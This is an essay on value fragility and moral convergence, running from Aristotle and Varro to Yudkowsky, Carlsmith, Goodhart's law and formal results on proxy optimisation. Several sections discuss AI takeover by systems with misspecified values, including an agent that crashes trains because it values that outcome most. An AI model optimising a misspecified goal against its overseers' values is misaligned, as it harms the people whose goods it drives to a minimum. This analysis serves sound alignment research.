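# Value fragility and whether people with different experiences can agree on the ultimate good

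## The question and the claims it contains

The ultimate good is whatever is good for its own sake and gives other things their worth. Pleasure, virtue, knowledge, the satisfaction of desire and eternal life have all had serious defenders, and after more than two thousand years of argument, people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about which it is.

Value fragility is one possible explanation for why these differences matter so much. It is the claim that if someone intensely optimises the future for one set of values, arranging everything in their power to satisfy those values as fully as possible, the result will be worth little according to a slightly different set. Two people who seem to differ only a little could then want very different worlds, once each had worked out their values and fully pursued them. Whether people with different experiences can come to agree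 on the ultimate good is a separate question.

### Two ancient statements of the problem

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle observed that people agree on what to call the highest good but disagree about what it is. Greek speakers called it *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", and equated it with living well. Most people, he wrote, take it to be something obvious such as pleasure, wealth or honour, while the wise give a different account. Even the same person will change his answer, naming health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor.

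Aristotle argued that people cannot want everything for the sake of something else, because the chain would then run on forever and desire would be empty. They must want something for its own sake. He rejected wealth as this final good because people want it for its uses. He rejected honour because it depends on those who give it, and because people seem to seek it as a sign that they are good. He also rejected virtue by itself, because a virtuous person could sleep through life or suffer terrible misfortune, and almost nobody would call such a life happy.

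But Aristotle also limited who could follow the argument. He thought the young make poor students of the subject because they lack experience of life, and that a listener needs a good upbringing to have the right starting points at all. Experience may let people see what is good, or people with the same upbringing may agree because of that upbringing, and Aristotle's text does not give an outsider an easy way to tell which.

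Three centuries later the Roman scholar Marcus Varro tried to count the possible answers. His book is known through Augustine, who reports in Book XIX of *The City of God* that Varro counted 288 possible schools of philosophy, whether or not anyone had founded them. Varro began with four things that people desire without being taught: pleasure, repose, the two combined, and the "primary objects of nature", a broad class that includes health, safety and mental gifts. A person may rank each of these below virtue, above it or equal to it, which makes twelve positions. Seeking the good for oneself alone or for one's friends too doubles the count to 24. Holding the view as certain or only as probable doubles it to 48, and living in the rough manner of the Cynics or like other philosophers doubles it to 96. The choice between a life of study, of public business or of both triples it to 288.

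Varro then dropped most of these distinctions. He argued that a man's dress, degree of confidence and working life make no difference to what he thinks the good is, and neither does his concern for his friends' share of it. That left twelve schools again. Pleasure and repose already fall within the primary objects of nature, so the twelve reduce to three: people should want nature's goods for the sake of virtue, virtue for the sake of nature's goods, or each for its own sake. Varro chose the last because he thought a human being is body and soul together and needs the goods of both.

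So by Varro's own reckoning, nearly all of the variety concerned something other than the ultimate good, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes for agreement. But three answers remained, and Augustine accepted none of them. He held that the supreme good is eternal life, which is not among the 288.

### The terms of the dispute

An instrumental good is one that people value because it leads to other goods. Suppose a woman takes extra shifts to earn money for train tickets to visit her grandson. The money and the tickets are instrumental goods. If someone asks why she wants to see him, she may have no further reason to give, in which case she treats seeing him as an ultimate good. Health is harder to classify, since on many views it matters only for what a healthy person can do and feel.

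Philosophers also call the ultimate good the "final" or "intrinsic" good. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) explain in *A Distinction in Value* that some philosophers separate the two. A thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. A dead parent's watch might have final value for its owner because it belonged to the parent, which is not an internal property of the watch. The question of whether people can agree on the ultimate good is about final value.

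The phrase "the ultimate good" also suggests that there is exactly one, which philosophers dispute. The dispute predates Aristotle. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he quotes an inscription at Delos that calls justice the finest thing, health the best, and getting what one desires the most pleasant, and he answers that happiness is the finest, best and most pleasant thing. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, describes the modern version. Monists believe in a single fundamental value, and their leading candidates are pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences and moral goodness. Pluralists believe in several, but disagree about how many and which.

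Blum illustrates one argument for pluralism with a mayor who builds a highway through a forest. The mayor correctly judges that this is the best option, yet she still regrets the loss of the forest. If only one value were at stake and she had secured as much of it as she could, she would seem to have nothing to regret. Monists reply that she could not have judged the highway better without a common measure. Pluralism also complicates agreement between people, because two pluralists who list the same values can still disagree about how much weight each one has.

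Reflection is revising one's values by learning facts, hearing arguments and removing inconsistencies. For example, a man who enjoys bacon learns how some farms keep pigs, notices that he would be outraged if anyone kept a dog that way, and changes either his diet or his view of how dogs may be treated. His values on reflection are the ones he would hold at the end of a process he accepts as the standard.

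Convergence means that people with different views come to agree. A jury that begins split and ends unanimous has converged in fact. If a jury stays split because a witness never turned up, it might still have converged under ideal conditions, which are roughly full information, sound reasoning and freedom from bias. Most philosophers who predict moral agreement mean agreement under ideal conditions, so current moral disagreement does not directly refute them.

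Fundamental disagreement is moral disagreement that would remain if the parties agreed on all non-moral facts and reasoned without error. Suppose two friends know that a dying man's late wife once had an affair. They agree that he will die happier if nobody tells him and that the secret affects no one else, but one friend still thinks the man ought to know. Their disagreement is fundamental if no fact or correction of their reasoning would resolve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) uses the word "radical" for nearly the same thing.

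Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If Jane believes that eating meat is wrong and Eric denies it, a realist thinks at least one of them is mistaken, as in a dispute over the age of the Earth. Moral anti-realism is the view that there are no such independent truths. Many anti-realists think that Jane and Eric have clashing attitudes, which the American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) compared to everyday disagreements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two people who want to dine together disagree about where to go because one wants music and the other wants quiet, but neither is mistaken.

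Neither view settles whether people will converge. Moral truths might exist without most people discovering them, and everyone might still have much the same attitudes even if there are no moral truths.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about ends

Voluntary euthanasia, in which a doctor ends the life of a competent patient who has asked for it, is a good example for examining the parts of a moral dispute. Suppose Maria wants it to be legal and Thomas does not.

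Much of their argument concerns facts. Thomas thinks that modern palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, has made euthanasia unnecessary. Maria can cite the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia*, which argues that even the best care fails to relieve all suffering and often causes nausea or constant drowsiness, and that a high proportion of the people in Oregon who sought a physician's help to die were already in hospice care. Thomas doubts that anyone can tell a settled wish to die from passing despair, and Maria proposes a waiting period. Thomas also fears that a law for patients who ask will lead to the killing of patients who cannot ask, and he cites the Netherlands and Belgium. Evidence could change one of their minds on each of these points.

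Suppose the evidence comes in and Thomas concedes everything. If those were his real reasons, he changes sides. If he still objects, he and Maria disagree about ends. Her case rests on the patient's well-being and on autonomy, meaning a person's authority over their own life. Thomas may hold that human life is inviolable. Some people who hold this deny that anyone can ever be better off dead, and no survey of patients would refute them, because this is a claim about what makes a life worth having. The philosopher David Velleman argues for a similar conclusion on different grounds. He reasons that a person's well-being matters only because the person matters, so nobody may destroy the person for the sake of their well-being.

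Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease may disagree in belief about whether a treatment works. Researchers who agree about what every treatment does may still disagree in attitude about which of two diseases should get the money. Stevenson thought moral disputes nearly always involve both kinds of disagreement, but are distinguished by the clash of attitudes. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he concluded that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yale then refused him tenure, apparently because of that conclusion.

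However, a dispute about ends need not be a fundamental disagreement. Thomas may accept, as the Catholic Church now does, that doctors can switch off the respirator of a patient with motor neurone disease who finds her condition intolerable and keeps asking them to. Maria will want to know why giving the same patient a lethal injection would be worse. He might answer that the doctor allows the death in the first case and intends it in the second, and she might question whether that difference matters so much. They are still reasoning, even though they have no facts left to settle. One of them could also be influenced by fear, self-interest or a failure of imagination. The disagreement is fundamental only if it would remain after they had finished reasoning and corrected for such influences, which is very difficult for an outsider to establish.

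### Three claims about values

"Values are fragile, so people rarely agree" contains several claims, which can be separated using distinctions from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024). Carlsmith was writing about what an artificial intelligence with slightly wrong values would do with the world, but he noted that the theoretical arguments could apply just as well between one human being and another.

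Value fragility, in his formulation, is the claim that if two agents' values on reflection differ slightly, each should expect, by default, that a future optimised very intensely for the other's values will be quite low in value. Because the claim takes this difference as given, it bears on how much two people stand to lose if they end up with different values, but not on whether they will.

Extremely non-convergent reflection is the claim that two people whose preferences, desires and moral convictions differ slightly today should expect to hold at least somewhat different values after reflection.

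Either claim can be true without the other. Two brothers, one a little more ambitious and the other a little fonder of comfort, might both reflect for years and become hedonists, people who hold that pleasure is the only ultimate good and suffering the only ultimate bad. If everyone else who starts out slightly different from a neighbour also ends up agreeing with that neighbour, reflection converges, but values may still be fragile. A world devoted entirely to pleasure might keep its inhabitants in a contented stupor. A hedonist who added the condition that pleasure counts only when people understand what they are pleased about would find almost nothing of worth there. Values can be fragile in this way even if nobody holds the amended view, because value fragility concerns sets of values and the results of pursuing them.

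In the opposite case, the brothers still disagree after reflection. Both want everyone to have enough food, company and freedom, but one also wants a few wild forests to survive. Their values differ permanently, but if the other brother got his way completely, the first would lose the forests and keep nearly everything else he cares about. Carlsmith's own example is starker. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a world built by someone who wants as many as possible, but the second person would be very dissatisfied with the first one's world, so fragility can hold in only one direction.

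Together, the two claims imply what Carlsmith calls real-world divergence: people who differ slightly today should expect to find one another's ideal futures nearly worthless. Neither claim establishes this alone. Their ideal futures could also diverge without values being fragile, if reflection turned slightly different people into wildly different ones. Carlsmith doubts the claim about reflection. He guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often end up with the same values, and he would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great. He offers these as impressions and thinks the terms are still too imprecise for a clear answer.

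The three claims are separate from the observation that people disagree now. Current disagreements might disappear after reflection, and people who agree today might find that they differ once they follow their views further.

Writers on the question of agreement tend to take one of four positions. Some expect people's views to diverge as they reflect, because each person starts from different convictions and has different standards for revising them. Others expect good reasoning to produce agreement, as it often has in the sciences. Hedonists tend to rely on experience, since everybody has felt pleasure and pain, and perhaps anyone who attends closely to them will see that pleasure is good and pain is bad. Still others doubt that agreement is needed, since people who will never share an ultimate good can still strike bargains and live under rules that each of them has reason to accept.

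## Why small differences in values might matter a great deal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, introduced the idea that value is fragile in his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). He worried about a future shaped by minds without human values. Later writers asked whether his reasons also apply to differences between people, and some tried to express the idea mathematically.

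### Futures that lack one value

Yudkowsky claimed that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it are inherited in detail from human morality and the standards people use to improve it. He thought a good future could still look unfamiliar, and was happy to imagine a galaxy of strange beings who enjoy pleasures he could not understand and trade in goods he could not picture. He thought people get a civilisation like this if things go well, but that the future will very probably be dull if human morality is not passed on in detail.

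To show how much has to go right, he imagined minds that have almost all human values and lack just one.

Suppose a mind lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. Nothing has gone wrong by its own values, since the experience is as good the billionth time as the first.

Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy most, but does not care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky also considered a mind that values everything except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no one consciously enjoys them. He said he did not know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confused him.

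Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values include more than one component whose loss alone would destroy all value. "A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, though he added that only some blows would do this.

Yudkowsky thought that an intelligent mind might not find endless repetition pointless, because the desire for novelty is a human trait and not a requirement of reason. An agent with a fixed goal has reason to try new things only until it has found something good, after which it usually does better to repeat the best option so far. Humans want novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful tactic into a goal in itself. A mind that lacks this goal isn't making a mistake that further thought would correct.

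The examples persuade only readers who share Yudkowsky's reaction to them, and some people do not. In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith mentions friends who are content with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with wonderful experiences that have no contact with reality. To them, the first two cases may describe a very good future. This disagreement weakens the examples as proof of what is valuable, but it strengthens the case that small differences between people's values can matter a great deal. If Carlsmith's friends would still hold these views after reflection, they would build a world that is nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's values.

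### Searching for the extreme

Yudkowsky sometimes made a broader claim. Carlsmith quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines someone randomly altering an exact, thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. Yudkowsky expected the value of the resulting world to fall rapidly. If he was right, almost any small change would be dangerous, not only the loss of boredom or consciousness.

The closest Carlsmith has found to a general argument is "extremal Goodhart". The name comes from Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. For example, a university department that rewards its staff for the number of papers they publish may get better research for a while, then many versions of the same paper. The extremal version concerns what happens when someone searches a very large range of options for the one with the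 highest score.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each score possible worlds by their own values, and their scores agree closely across all the worlds that people now encounter. Sam then gains the power to arrange matter however he likes, so he can choose from a vastly larger range of worlds. The argument depends on the assumption that their scores are uncorrelated outside the familiar range. If so, Ruth should expect Sam's favourite world to be about as good by her values as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to her.

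Carlsmith illustrates how this could happen between moral theories with the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison to the San Francisco area's railway. A passenger going from Balboa Park to West Oakland can take any line, because they all share the same track. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Alexander compares everyday morality to the shared track. Whatever their theory, people agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, partly because they built their theories to fit such cases. He then imagines people following their theories to the extreme, where utilitarians fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious believers spend their time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and people who believe in strict moral rules all become libertarians.

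These are caricatures, and few defenders of the theories would recognise their own ideal in them. But theories that fit everyday cases well can still disagree about a great deal else. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a less exaggerated example. Some people think a life goes well when it contains good experiences, some when the person gets what they want, and some when it also contains things like knowledge and friendship. Today all three groups can agree that money, education and health usually help. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings might fill the world with creatures in permanent bliss who have no knowledge or friends, and the three groups would then disagree about whether it had achieved anything.

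Carlsmith gives an example of an even closer pair. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and often belong to the same online communities. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might be satisfied with an empty one.

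Carlsmith does not think extremal Goodhart is an airtight argument, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. As he states it, the argument also sets no minimum on how large a difference in values must be to matter. Someone who reads a book or falls in love ends up with slightly different values. If any difference is enough, they should dread handing the future to the person they will be next week. Carlsmith does not attribute that conclusion to Yudkowsky, but he thinks the argument leads somewhat towards it. To avoid it, one has to say which small differences matter.

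### When small differences stay small

Suppose Ruth and Sam score every possible world on a common scale, and their scores for the same world never differ by more than some amount ε. Sam chooses his favourite world, S. Ruth would have chosen R. Her loss has a limit, and the proof takes three lines:

- Ruth's score for S is at least Sam's score for S minus ε, because their scores never differ by more than ε.
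- Sam's score for S is at least as high as his score for R, because S is his favourite.
- Sam's score for R is at least Ruth's score for R minus ε, again because their scores never differ by more than ε.

So Ruth's score for S is at most 2ε below her score for R. If the scale runs from 0 to 100 and her scores never differ from Sam's by more than 3 points, she loses at most 6 points, no matter how many worlds there are or how intensely Sam optimises.

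If Sam's ideal world is a disaster for Ruth, they disagree enormously about at least that world. Their values can be only slightly different in some other sense, for example if they agree about most worlds or about all the familiar ones. A reader raised this point in a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay and concluded that the danger lies in how values generalise, since a close approximation does no harm if it stays close everywhere.

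In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what happens when two sets of values agree about most worlds. They were thinking of AI training, but their theorems apply to any two functions that assign values to states of the world. In their simplest example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which allow four outcomes. People assign 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two outcomes with one unnecessary turn, and 0 to a crash. An agent assigns the same values to the first three outcomes, but 1 to a crash. Although it agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, it will crash the trains because it values that outcome most.

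The theorem behind the example covers any finite number of outcomes. If people regard no outcome as perfect, an agent that disagrees with them about a single outcome could still choose the worst one, because it might most like the outcome they like least. Twenty switches produce more than a million outcomes, so an agent could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst. People are safer if they regard several outcomes as perfect, because the agent must then undervalue all of those, as well as overvalue a terrible one, to choose the terrible one. Cross and colleagues also prove that when outcomes vary continuously, a disastrous set of values always exists, however rarely it is allowed to disagree with people's values. They construct it by adding a very narrow spike to people's values at the point they like least.

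The proofs show that such values exist, but not how likely anyone is to have them. Winter Cross concedes this in a plain-language summary, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, and describes the construction with spikes as "not particularly natural". Cross also accepts that values which stay close everywhere rule out the worst results, but doubts that anyone could guarantee such closeness. Two friends could likewise compare their reactions to hundreds of imaginary worlds and never reach the one that would divide them. Still, it would be odd if they agreed about everything except a single arrangement of railway switches, because human disagreements usually have reasons that tend to affect many cases at once.

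### Correlation and heavy tails

A more realistic assumption might be that Ruth's and Sam's scores tend to rise and fall together without matching exactly. Suppose each person's scores follow a bell curve, and the two have a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. Sam picks his favourite from a million options. On average, he scores it about 4.9 standard deviations above his mean. Ruth's expected score for the same option is 0.9 times as high, or about 4.4 standard deviations above her mean. If she had chosen for herself, she would have got about 4.9.

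Her favourite may well be a different option, but she keeps nine-tenths of the possible gain over an average option. This proportion does not shrink as the number of options grows. With a billion options, she can expect about 5.5 from Sam's choice and 6.1 from her own. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave her with half the gain. So imperfect correlation alone is not enough to destroy value. The extremal Goodhart argument holds only if the correlation fails at the extremes, which does not happen in a joint normal distribution.

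Giving one person more options to choose from can leave another worse off when the difference between their values has a heavy tail, meaning that very large differences are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. Wealth has this kind of distribution. Suppose Ruth's scores for the options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sam's score for each option is Ruth's score plus an unrelated amount, and the chance that this amount exceeds any number t, from 1 upwards, is 1 in t². Among a million options, Ruth's highest score will be about 4.9, but the largest added amount will be around 1,000. Sam's favourite will almost certainly be the option with the largest added amount. Because that amount is unrelated to Ruth's score, she should expect his favourite to be only average by her values. She would have gained more by letting him choose from ten options than from a million.

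Thomas Kwa and colleagues prove general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They treat the score that someone optimises as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error has a heavy tail, the score can become arbitrarily high while true utility stays about where it started. If the error has a light tail and is independent of true utility, optimising the score can raise true utility without limit. They first prove this for a process with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour, then get similar results, under some additional technical conditions, by considering only options whose score exceeds a high threshold.

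The example also depends on Ruth's own scores having a light tail. If their tail were as heavy as the tail of the difference, an enormous score from Sam could just as easily come from something Ruth loves. It therefore matters whether two people place enormous value on the same few things. A believer who thinks one soul's salvation outweighs all earthly happiness and an atheist who thinks it is worth nothing could agree about nearly every practical question and still differ in this way.

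### How goods combine

People who value the same things but weight them slightly differently can want very different worlds, yet each can still value the other's ideal world almost as much as their own. Suppose Ruth and Sam both value music and wilderness, and they have 100 units of resources to divide between them. Ruth values each unit spent on music at 51 and each unit spent on wilderness at 49, and Sam's values are the reverse. Ruth's ideal world is then all music, and Sam's is all wilderness. But Ruth values her own ideal at 5,100 and Sam's at 4,900, so she loses only about 4% if he gets his way.

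The result changes if Ruth needs both goods. Suppose she values a world by multiplying its amount of music by its amount of wilderness, so that a world missing either one is worth nothing to her. Her ideal is now 50 units of each, which has a value of 2,500, while Sam's all-wilderness world has a value of zero to her. She and Sam still agree that adding music or wilderness to any ordinary mixture would improve it.

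Cross and colleagues prove a general result about value functions that increase with every good people care about but trade the goods off at different rates. For example, a restaurant with a limited budget may want to serve many meals and satisfy its customers. Among the plans that waste nothing, one spends the whole budget on cheap meals and abandons customer satisfaction. Some value function that rewards both more meals and more satisfaction is maximized by this plan. The same is true of every other plan that wastes nothing, so the possible loss is as large as the gap between the best and the worst of them. However, some of these value functions trade the goods off at very different rates, so not all of them are slight variations.

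Omitting a good from the measure altogether has a more predictable effect. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines a theorem by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If every good requires resources, anyone who maximises a measure that omits some goods will reduce the omitted ones to their lowest possible level, since any resources still supporting them could go to the goods it includes. This is a formal version of what happens in Yudkowsky's cases.

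Neth stresses that this need not be harmful. In his example, a world's value is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and each gets harder to increase as the amount of it grows. The best attainable world has about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. Someone who cares only about happiness will produce 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if it began with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

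He then looks for a condition that makes the omission harmful. His preferred condition is that the omitted good is not already at its minimum, and that every attainable world where it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This seems a fair way to state what Yudkowsky needs. Yudkowsky thinks no amount of joy could make up for having no real discoveries or no real friends, while a hedonist thinks enough joy could. They can agree about the theorem and still disagree about whether its condition applies.

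### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a model in which many goods are indispensable in this way. They ask how hard it would be to reach a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They measure value by comparing gambles, so a future has less than half the value of the best one if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and human extinction would be better than getting the lesser future for certain.

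Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a world they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, and hardly any animal suffers. Moorhouse and MacAskill list ways in which this world could still fall far short, even though it sounds like one that almost anybody would accept. It might be far smaller than it should be, or its people might live nearly identical lives when variety matters. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or tolerate some suffering for the sake of freedom when suffering matters much more than they think. They might never notice these failures, because they would be getting what they want.

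A single flaw could do great damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. With ten factors, a future that scores 100% on nine and 5% on the tenth is worth only 5% of the maximum. A future that scores 80% on all ten is worth 0.8^10, or about 11% of the maximum, whereas it would be worth 80% if the factors were added with equal weights. When the factors are multiplied, a future needs to score about 93% on each to reach half of the maximum, and about 99% on each to reach 90%.

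Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider futures whose scores on each factor are random, with every score from 0 to 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, even though the average score on each factor is 0.5. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand is worth about 0.48. They compare this with personal wealth, where people who do well on every contributing factor can end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most of them. They also compare it with a life that is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain.

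These comparisons make the model plausible for some goods, but they do not show that all goods combine by multiplication. Chronic pain ruins a life partly by making it hard to work, sleep and enjoy one's friends, so some of the damage comes from its effects on other goods. And many people would say that a happy world without much art has lost something but is still good. If they are right, the factor for art in a product model never falls to zero. If its lowest value were 0.7, a world that neglected art completely would lose only 30% of its value.

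The random scores also describe futures that nobody is aiming at, whereas Sam is aiming at something. If he and Ruth share nine factors out of ten, he will try to maximize all nine, and Ruth's loss will depend on the tenth. If the tenth doesn't compete for resources with the things he cares about, he may leave it alone. If it does, Neth explains why it will probably sink as low as it can go, and Ruth's loss will then depend on how low that is.

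### Which moral views are the most demanding

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures are mostly great on that view, and "easygoing" if a wide range are. To judge how fussy a view is, they ask how likely a mostly great future would be if nobody tried much harder than today to produce the best one. On a very fussy view, the chance might be less than 1%.

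Among views that put no upper limit on value, they think the most plausible are those on which value increases in proportion to resources, and they argue that these views are fussy. On these views, two happy planets are twice as good as one, and so on without end. They estimate that future civilisation could reach about 20 billion galaxies. An excellent society that filled the Milky Way and spread no further would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

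A near-best future would have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others. Their evidence is suggestive at most. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic seizures similarly. In one survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half rated the most intense at least twice as intense as the next. If the best uses are in fact far better than the rest, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future consists of as many copies of it as possible.

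Small differences between people look most dangerous in this setting. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians who split into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Each group would want to fill the universe with its own version, and might see little value in the others'. The 2ε result applies here too. If the second-best version of bliss is 95% as good as the best, each group can be happy with the others' universe. The disagreement is serious only if versions slightly different from the best are worth much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe they are, but a remark in Russell's autobiography cannot establish this.

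Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that putting an upper limit on value usually fails to make a view easier to satisfy. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can add only a tiny fraction to whatever exists elsewhere. Over such a small range, value rises in nearly a straight line, even if it eventually levels off. In practice, the view is as hard to satisfy as one without a limit.

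The limit might instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, in which case much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose it adds up the goods and the bads separately and applies a limit to each, and that a common-sense utopia around one star gets more than halfway to the upper limit. If the view treats goods and bads alike, one star system's worth of misery gets just as far towards the lower limit. A civilisation that filled all the galaxies with joy but allowed that much misery would then lose more than half of the achievable value. Most people also think the worst things are worse than the best things are good, which makes the view fussier still.

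If the view subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the limit, it is probably easygoing. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, oddly, a million galaxies of misery exactly balanced by a million galaxies of joy would then count as no better than extinction, and adding one small utopia around a single star would make the total mostly great.

They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, but admit that this is hard to accept. On a fussy view, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Someone who finds this absurd could reasonably take it as evidence against fussy views, particularly since the argument covers only views that can rank every pair of prospects and that obey the usual axioms of expected utility. It doesn't apply to the view that some futures are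 too different to compare.

### Objections

Katja Grace, a researcher who works on the future of AI, objected that Yudkowsky's examples are a special kind of small difference, and Carlsmith agrees. Each example removes one value entirely and leaves the rest intact. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to say that it has nostrils. A computer that has learned from many pictures of faces also makes errors, but the result usually still looks very much like a face. If most differences between people's values are like the computer's errors, we can learn little about them from Yudkowsky's examples.

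The mathematics supports Grace to some extent. Omitting a good drives it to its minimum, while an error that is small everywhere causes almost no loss. Cross and colleagues show that disasters can occur without any omission, but not that such disasters are common. A better reply to Grace is that some human disagreements do look like omissions. Carlsmith's friends who are happy with simulated experience give no weight as an end to contact with reality, which Yudkowsky values. Many religious people would say that atheists likewise give no weight to the worship of God.

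Value may also be less fragile for people whose wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose Ruth wants a good life for everyone she loves and a few wild valleys, and has no use for a second galaxy. Many possible futures could give her everything she wants. But someone still has to want to give it to her, and Sam may want the atoms in her valleys for something else. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that people's desires for themselves and their families would reach such a limit, which he regards as a convenient empirical hypothesis.

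People who care mainly about preventing suffering have less to fear from others. Carlsmith notes that they are comparatively content with a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, since none of these can suffer. Most random arrangements of matter would suit them, so the last step of the extremal Goodhart argument fails for them. A negative utilitarian could also accept a classical utilitarian's universe of pure bliss, but the classical utilitarian would see an empty universe as an immense loss. Some worlds that other people might want would still be bad by the negative utilitarian's standards. Someone who loves wild nature, for example, may want billions of planets on which animals eat one another, which a person concerned about suffering would consider much worse than rocks.

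People can care about what others want. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith suggests that a fairly small amount of this "niceness" could make value fragility false, especially between people whose wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose Sam controls 20 billion galaxies and gives 99% of the weight to his own values and 1% to Ruth's. If they both value galaxies in proportion to their number, each galaxy does more good in Sam's eyes when he spends it on himself, so he keeps them all. But if one galaxy would satisfy Ruth completely, he can give her everything she wants by giving up one 20-billionth of his galaxies, and a weight of 1% is far more than enough for him to do so.

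Carlsmith adds that Sam must understand what Ruth wants and help her by her own standards. If he gives her what he thinks she ought to want, he is acting on his own values again, and she may end up with a valley that is better only by his standards. Ruth might prefer to bargain with him rather than rely on his kindness, which she could do if she has something he wants. How much either of them needs kindness or a bargain depends on whether their values would still differ after both had thought carefully about them.

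## The case that reflection leads people to different answers

Some philosophers expect that people like Ruth and Sam would still have different values after thinking carefully. They accept that reflection exposes false beliefs and bad arguments. But they argue that facts and logic leave many questions about what to value unsettled, so two people can reflect for as long as they like and still disagree, without either having made a mistake that the other could point out.

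### Coherent eccentrics

In 1999 the American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula is ideally coherent. His beliefs are true, his aims never conflict, and he always takes the most effective means to them. Learning more about pain will not change him, because he already knows what it is like for his victims, and that is why he inflicts it.

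Sharon Street, another American philosopher, discussed several such characters in a 2009 paper and called them "ideally coherent eccentrics". John Rawls invented one of them, a man who wants above all to count blades of grass. The British philosopher Derek Parfit invented another, a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he does not care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday.

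*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post about Street's paper, describes one reading of Parfit's man on which his preferences change at midnight, so that when Tuesday comes he regrets having booked an agonising operation for that day. As Street points out, his earlier and later selves are then effectively in conflict, so he is hardly coherent. To make him coherent, we have to suppose that he still doesn't care about the pain on the Tuesday itself. This makes him much stranger, but it is harder to say which rule of reasoning he has broken.

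Making a person's judgments coherent does correct some mistakes. Under Street's constructivism, a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own judgments about what to do. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives two of her examples. If a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way, she has a reason to fly even if she has not realised it. If she judges that she should eat a bowl of chili, but it contains nuts and she is allergic, her much deeper commitment to a long and healthy life overrides that judgment. In both cases, the correction starts from something she already values. Caligula has no such value from which to correct his aim, so an adviser could only help him torture people more efficiently.

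Less shocking cases have the same structure. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, takes up the philosopher G. E. Moore's argument that two people could agree on every empirical fact and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not have missed a natural fact, misunderstood a concept or made a logical error. Gibbard concludes that if people have moral knowledge at all, it must depend on something besides these, and the usual candidate is intuition. But appealing to intuition doesn't settle the disagreement if the two people's intuitions differ.

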